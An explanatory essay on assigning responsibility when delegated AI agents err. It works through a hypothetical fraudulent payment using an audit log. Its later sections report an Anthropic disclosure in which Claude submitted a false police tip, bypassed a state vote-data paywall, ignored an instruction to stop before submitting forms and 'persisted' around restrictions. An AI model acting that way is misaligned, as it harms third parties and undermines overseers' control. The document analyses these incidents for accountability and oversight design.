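Once the clerk or S has taken over the remaining invoices, the unpaid supplier, the company's auditor and its insurer may all ask how one payment went to the wrong account and who should be held responsible. None of them saw it happen, so they depend on what the company's systems recorded at the time.

### What the record has to contain

A simple log might note only that Q paid $4,000 at 11:05. As Bucci and Lu point out, an outsider may be able to see that an action took place and still not know whether it complied with the delegations behind it. To reconstruct the event, an outsider needs:

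- the original grant, with its purpose, limits and expiry
- each delegation link, with the number of its parent grant
- the risk signal and the score at that moment
- the rule that the system applied, its version and who approved it
- who or what made each decision, and what information they had
- when each gateway began to enforce the decision
- the effects that followed, taken from the bank's records and not from Q's

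Suppose a thief emails the company in a supplier's name and gives a new bank account. The record for that supplier's invoice, number 118, could look like this:

| Time | Event | Recorded by |
|---|---|---|
| 09:00:00 | M authorises P to pay invoices up to $50,000 until 18:00 (grant G2, under G1) | Authorization server |
| 09:05:00 | P authorises Q to pay until 13:00 (G3, under G2); Q appoints V to check suppliers | Authorization server |
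| 10:51:20 | V confirms the new account after reading only the email | Payment gateway 2 |
| 10:57:00 | A third supplier's bank details change; Q's score falls from 0.535 to 0.24; an alert goes to the clerk | Monitor |
| 10:57:01 | Under rule 3, which M approved, a fall of more than 0.10 limits Q to drafting payments; the order goes to both gateways | Monitor |
| 10:57:02 | Gateway 1 enforces the order | Gateway 1 |
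| 10:58:10 | Gateway 2 accepts Q's $4,000 payment and puts it in the queue | Gateway 2 |
| 10:58:40 | Gateway 2 enforces the order | Gateway 2 |
| 11:00:00 | The clerk opens the alert and suspends Q | Authorization server |
| 11:04:00 | The queue program sends the payment to the bank without checking Q's permissions | Queue |
| 11:05:00 | The bank pays the thief | Bank |
| 11:20:00 | The supplier tells the clerk by telephone that it never changed its bank | Clerk |

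### Four questions about invoice 118

**Who granted the authority?** M authorised P, P authorised Q, and Q appointed V. All three links were valid when Q sent the order. M meant to pay real suppliers, but Q's token contained nothing that could be used to tell a supplier's account from a thief's, so the company relied on V to check.

**Who could have stopped the payment?** Several parties could have, each for a limited time:

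| Last chance | Party | What it could have done |
|---|---|---|
| 10:51:20 | V | Withheld its confirmation |
| 10:58:10 | P or the clerk | Suspended Q |
| 10:58:10 | Gateway 2 | Applied the order from 10:57:01 |
| 11:04:00 | Operator | Deleted the payment from the queue |
| 11:05:00 | Bank | Refused the payment |

The operator and the bank had the power to stop it but no reason to, because nobody had told them about the alarm.

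The alert reached the clerk's screen at 10:57, but the clerk didn't open it until 11:00. If the record had only the delivery time, an investigator might wrongly conclude that the clerk saw the alert at 10:57 and did nothing for three minutes. When the clerk did open it, the clerk learned only about an unusual pattern, and nobody at the company knew about the fraud until the supplier answered the telephone.

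Gateway 2 accepted the payment 30 seconds before it began to enforce the order. The clerk suspended Q after enforcement began, but four minutes before the payment left the company. The suspension would have stopped the payment if the queue program had checked whether Q still had permission to pay.

Much of the responsibility therefore lies with whoever allowed that program to skip the check, and that person's name isn't in the record. Bucci and Lu would treat any choice to weaken such a check as a risk decision that somebody must explicitly authorise and document. They also want organisations to decide in advance whether an action already under way when authority is revoked may finish. If M had approved a rule that payments always go through once accepted, M would be responsible for this one.

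### Making the record hard to dispute

Bucci and Lu use the term non-repudiation for a property of records that prevents the responsible party from credibly denying what happened. One way to achieve it is to link the entries. Each new entry includes a hash of the previous one:

hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, entryₙ)

If somebody changes the third entry, its hash changes, and so does every hash after it. But an operator who controls the whole log could rewrite an entry and recompute all the hashes from that point on. The company can guard against this by sending the latest hash to the bank or an auditor every few minutes, because a rewritten log wouldn't match the hash they hold.

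Neither hashes nor signatures prove that an entry was true when a machine wrote it. If gateway 2's clock was 90 seconds fast, the gateway would have accepted the payment at 10:56:40, before the alarm, and would not have been late. Each gateway should also record the number of the last permission change it had applied. With that number, an investigator can tell which rules the gateway was using without relying on its clock.

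### Authority, causes and legal liability

The chain of authority for invoice 118 runs from M through P to Q. M hardly appears in the chain of causes, which starts with the thief, who had no authority, and continues through the email, V's mistake, Q's order, the slow gateway and the queue.

Bucci and Lu distinguish systems that influence a decision by giving advice from systems that exercise authority by carrying out actions. An investigator needs to examine both influence and authority. V only checked the account, while Q exercised the authority to pay. An investigator who looked only at the authority to pay would find nothing wrong with V, although the payment could not have gone ahead without V's confirmation.

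Legal liability is a separate matter that depends on statutes, contracts and often on what a person knew or should have known. Although the bank was the last party able to stop the payment, it may owe the company nothing if it followed a valid order. The company may still owe the supplier $4,000, even though the thief needed only the supplier's name.

### Who should answer

One position is that the user should be held responsible, because the user chose to delegate and benefits from the work. Bucci and Lu state that no automated system generates authority of its own, so a person or organisation is always behind an agent's grant. This stops people from blaming "the AI". But M had no control over the queue and couldn't predict which steps the agents would choose. M can fairly be held responsible for the breadth of the grant, for example if M allowed $50,000 on a day when the invoices came to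 $25,000.

It makes more sense to hold the deploying organisation responsible for most of what went wrong with invoice 118. The organisation chose the agents, built the queue and decided how many alerts one clerk should handle, so it is also best able to prevent a repeat.

Its control has limits, though. Reid and colleagues distinguish three settings. In the first, one organisation governs every agent and can act on the whole system. In the second, several organisations share an environment under agreed rules, and none controls all of it. In the third, agents meet on the open internet with no central authority. If V belonged to an outside credit-checking firm, M's company could not inspect or correct V. The firm would have little reason to improve V if the company bore the whole loss, so the two should agree beforehand on who pays for a wrong confirmation.

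Others hold the model's developer responsible, because nobody else can change how the model was trained. California is making a version of this argument in court. On 16 November 2026 its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over a security incident during testing in July. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), the state alleges that the company knowingly developed and tested advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring, and that the incident was foreseeable. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that the state wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them.

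OpenAI replies that it has strengthened its safeguards and that the suit singles it out over a challenge every major AI lab has identified. That could help either side, because if every lab has the problem, OpenAI may not have been unusually careless but may have had good reason to expect trouble. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* notes that no court has ruled on the claims. Even a ruling might not help M's company much, because OpenAI was running its own models. Responsibility is harder to assign when a developer's customer connects a model to a bank account and leaves out the checks.

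### The human monitor and the "moral crumple zone"

The remaining candidate for responsibility is the clerk, who was watching the agents and could have stopped them. Madeleine Clare Elish objected to this kind of reasoning in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. Elish argued that the human operator of an automated system can similarly protect the system and its makers by absorbing the blame, even when the operator had little control over what happened.

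One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A light on the control panel showed that the signal to close a valve had been sent, but not whether the valve had closed. The valve was stuck open, and the operators received much of the blame for misreading the situation. The clerk who suspended Q at eleven was in a similar position, because the screen would have shown Q as suspended while the payment was still in the queue.

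One reply is that anyone who accepts the job of monitor also accepts a duty, and that monitors would have less reason to read the alerts if they were never held responsible. Blaming a clerk who ignores a clear warning for an hour is fair, but on invoice 118 the clerk had only 70 seconds between the alert and Q's order.

Companies can train monitors and give them better information, but this helps only up to a point. In Anthropic's test of approval requests, paid testers missed 86 per cent of the dangerous commands, so a single miss is weak evidence that the person who missed it was careless. Workload matters too, since one clerk could not check all 109 of the company's alarms in a single shift.

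Bucci and Lu offer a different way out. When agents act at machine speed, they argue, human control can't consist of reviewing each action. People exercise it by setting limits in advance and making sure that the system enforces them. Responsibility then moves from the clerk to whoever set the limits. The clerk still has a role in unusual cases, where the company should blame the clerk only if the record shows that:

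- the alert arrived early enough for somebody to act on it
- it included the information needed to decide, or said how to get it
- the clerk's other work left time to read it
- the clerk's order to stop would have worked

The clerk in the invoice run was not to blame for any failure to meet these conditions, because the alert came late and the stop order did not reach the queue.

### Responsibility for stopping an agent, or for not stopping it

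A suspension can also do harm, and someone has to be responsible for it. The company breaks even if one alarm in 160 is genuine, so a clerk could wrongly stop Q 159 times for each fraud prevented and still be following a sensible rule. If the company reprimanded the clerk for each false alarm, the clerk would soon hesitate over genuine ones. The company should accept the losses from false alarms itself and examine the clerk's decision only if the clerk had no reason for it.

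If the suspension delayed a part that a factory urgently needed, it is better to ask why nobody had listed the supplier as critical beforehand.

When somebody ignores an alarm, the record should show whether nobody opened it or the clerk opened and dismissed it. If only 9 per cent of alarms are right, the clerk will be correct to dismiss about nine in ten, so one wrong dismissal reveals little. It is more useful to know whether the clerk made the phone call that the alarm required. The system can also ask the clerk for a short reason for each dismissal. A clerk who dismisses forty alarms in a minute has probably stopped reading them, and the operator should find out why.

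Responsibility for what an automatic rule does is harder to assign. Suppose an engineer, tired of false alarms, had changed the threshold in rule 3 from 0.10 to 0.30 and then left the company. Q's score fell by 0.295, so the system would have left Q's authority unchanged. The monitor would have worked as written, and no one who had decided that a fall of that size was acceptable would still be at the company.

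To avoid this, the company can assign each rule to a post, such as finance manager, so the rule always has a current owner. The owner should approve every change, and a relaxed threshold should return to its stricter value after a few months unless the owner renews it. Bucci and Lu similarly recommend checking periodically that an organisation's controls still match what it intends.

### The false tip to the Philadelphia police

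On 9 October 2026, Anthropic published a report on unintended actions its Claude models had taken on real websites during evaluations and internal use. In the best-known case, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder.

Claude's task was to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages, one of which had a form for tips. Claude wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description near a street named on the page. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports that the page described no suspect and that Claude left the optional name and contact fields blank. The tip went to spam and never reached investigators.

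The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* gives the dates:

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days after the tip |
|---|---|---|
| 18 July | Claude submits the tip | 0 |
| 28 September | Anthropic finds it | 72 |
| 7 October | Anthropic notifies the police | 81 |
| 9 October | Anthropic publishes its report | 83 |

The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable". Detection took 72 of the 81 days before they heard about it, so immediate notification would have shortened the delay by only nine days. ITmedia's *「警察に虚偽情報を送信」 Claudeが“軽微な違反”をやりたい放題* dates the notice to 8 October, after Anthropic had completed technical checks.

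Anthropic had a transcript of the session but had not found the tip in it. Engadget's *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites* reports that the company began reviewing its transcripts in July, after OpenAI disclosed an incident of its own. ITmedia adds that the review first concentrated on cybersecurity evaluations that were supposed to have no internet access, and later expanded to tests that used live websites, the kind that produced the tip.

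The volume of material helps explain the delay. A related search covered 481 million transcripts, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. Records can help assign responsibility afterwards, but they can't shorten the revocation delay if nobody reads them. The testing process that produced the tip continued until Anthropic found it.

The four questions are easier to answer here than for invoice 118. Anthropic granted the authority. According to The Pulse of NH, Anthropic's instructions barred Claude from logging in, opening accounts, giving personal data, buying things and sending anything destructive, but left it free to submit forms. Anthropic could have stopped the tip by barring form submissions in the instructions or blocking them in Claude's web tools. There is no sign that anybody knew before 28 September, and by then it was too late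 to prevent anything.

In another test, the same model had instructions to stop before the final submission of a form, but it submitted several forms because it expected another confirmation page. Although the instructions were mainly at fault for the police form, here they covered the case. The fault lay in the model's behaviour and the lack of a gateway to enforce the rule. An investigator with only the submitted forms could not tell which kind of fault had occurred.

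Anthropic developed Claude, deployed it and set the task, so there is no dispute over whose agent it was, but legal liability is still unclear. Pennsylvania law makes it a misdemeanour for "a person" to knowingly give police false reports (The Times of Israel, *Anthropic reveals AI model submitted false homicide tip to police*). A model is probably not a person under that law, and no employee appears to have known about the tip when Claude sent it, so possibly nobody committed the offence.

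After the report, US officials said they were now requiring AI companies to notify affected parties, according to Ghaffary in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites*. Notification doesn't guarantee that the public finds out. In another case from the report, Claude obtained vote counts that the state of Georgia charges for, though no one had told it to bypass the payment. A person familiar with the matter told Axios that Anthropic had informed Georgia's secretary of state and the White House weeks before the state's name became public. According to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Claude AI Bypassed Georgia Vote Data Paywall Without Human Authorisation*, the same person said that federal officials had urged the state office to disclose the incident sooner and that it hadn't.

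Anthropic has since cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. It has also built tools that detect and block the actions in the report. In a test, the tools blocked every reported case, but Anthropic built them with those cases in view, so the result is weak evidence that they would block new ones. Anthropic is also changing Claude's training. *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (Anderson, 2026) reports that most of the incidents involved what Anthropic calls persistence, in which Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping.

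### What a complete log leaves out

Anthropic had the full transcript of the false tip and still described Claude's motive cautiously. It said that Claude seemed, from the transcript, to be producing example content and not trying to deceive anyone, but that further analysis might change this view. A log can contain every word a model reads and writes without showing which of them led to the action. The model's own explanation isn't conclusive either, because the model may give a plausible reason that had no influence on what it did.

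A transcript can also mislead an investigator about the model's surroundings. In several earlier security incidents, Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected to the open internet. The transcript alone would not show that what Claude had been told was false, so the record also needs to include the settings of the test environment.

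For an independent investigation of those incidents, Anthropic gave METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, access to transcripts from outside the period in which they occurred. It also let employees share confidential information with METR. M's company should expect an investigator to need the same kind of access, since only the people who built the payment queue can explain why it doesn't check grants.

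Detailed records create their own risks. The record for invoice 118 includes a supplier's bank details, private emails and the exact minute at which the clerk opened an alert. Another thief could also learn from it that the queue doesn't check permissions. Anthropic left most of the affected organisations out of its report, at the request of some of them, to protect their systems.

The company can keep the emails and account numbers in a restricted store and put only their hashes in the log that outsiders see. A plain hash isn't enough for an account number, because if the number has eight digits, a computer can quickly try all 100 million possibilities. The company should combine each number with a long random value before hashing it and keep that value in the restricted store. If it later deletes the number and the random value, the log remains intact, but nobody can recover the number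 from it.

Deleting records early protects privacy but can remove evidence. Anthropic found the false tip after 72 days, so a company that deleted its transcripts after 30 days would no longer have had the record of it. M's company could keep the grants, decisions and hashes for several years, but the emails only until the period for disputing a payment has passed.
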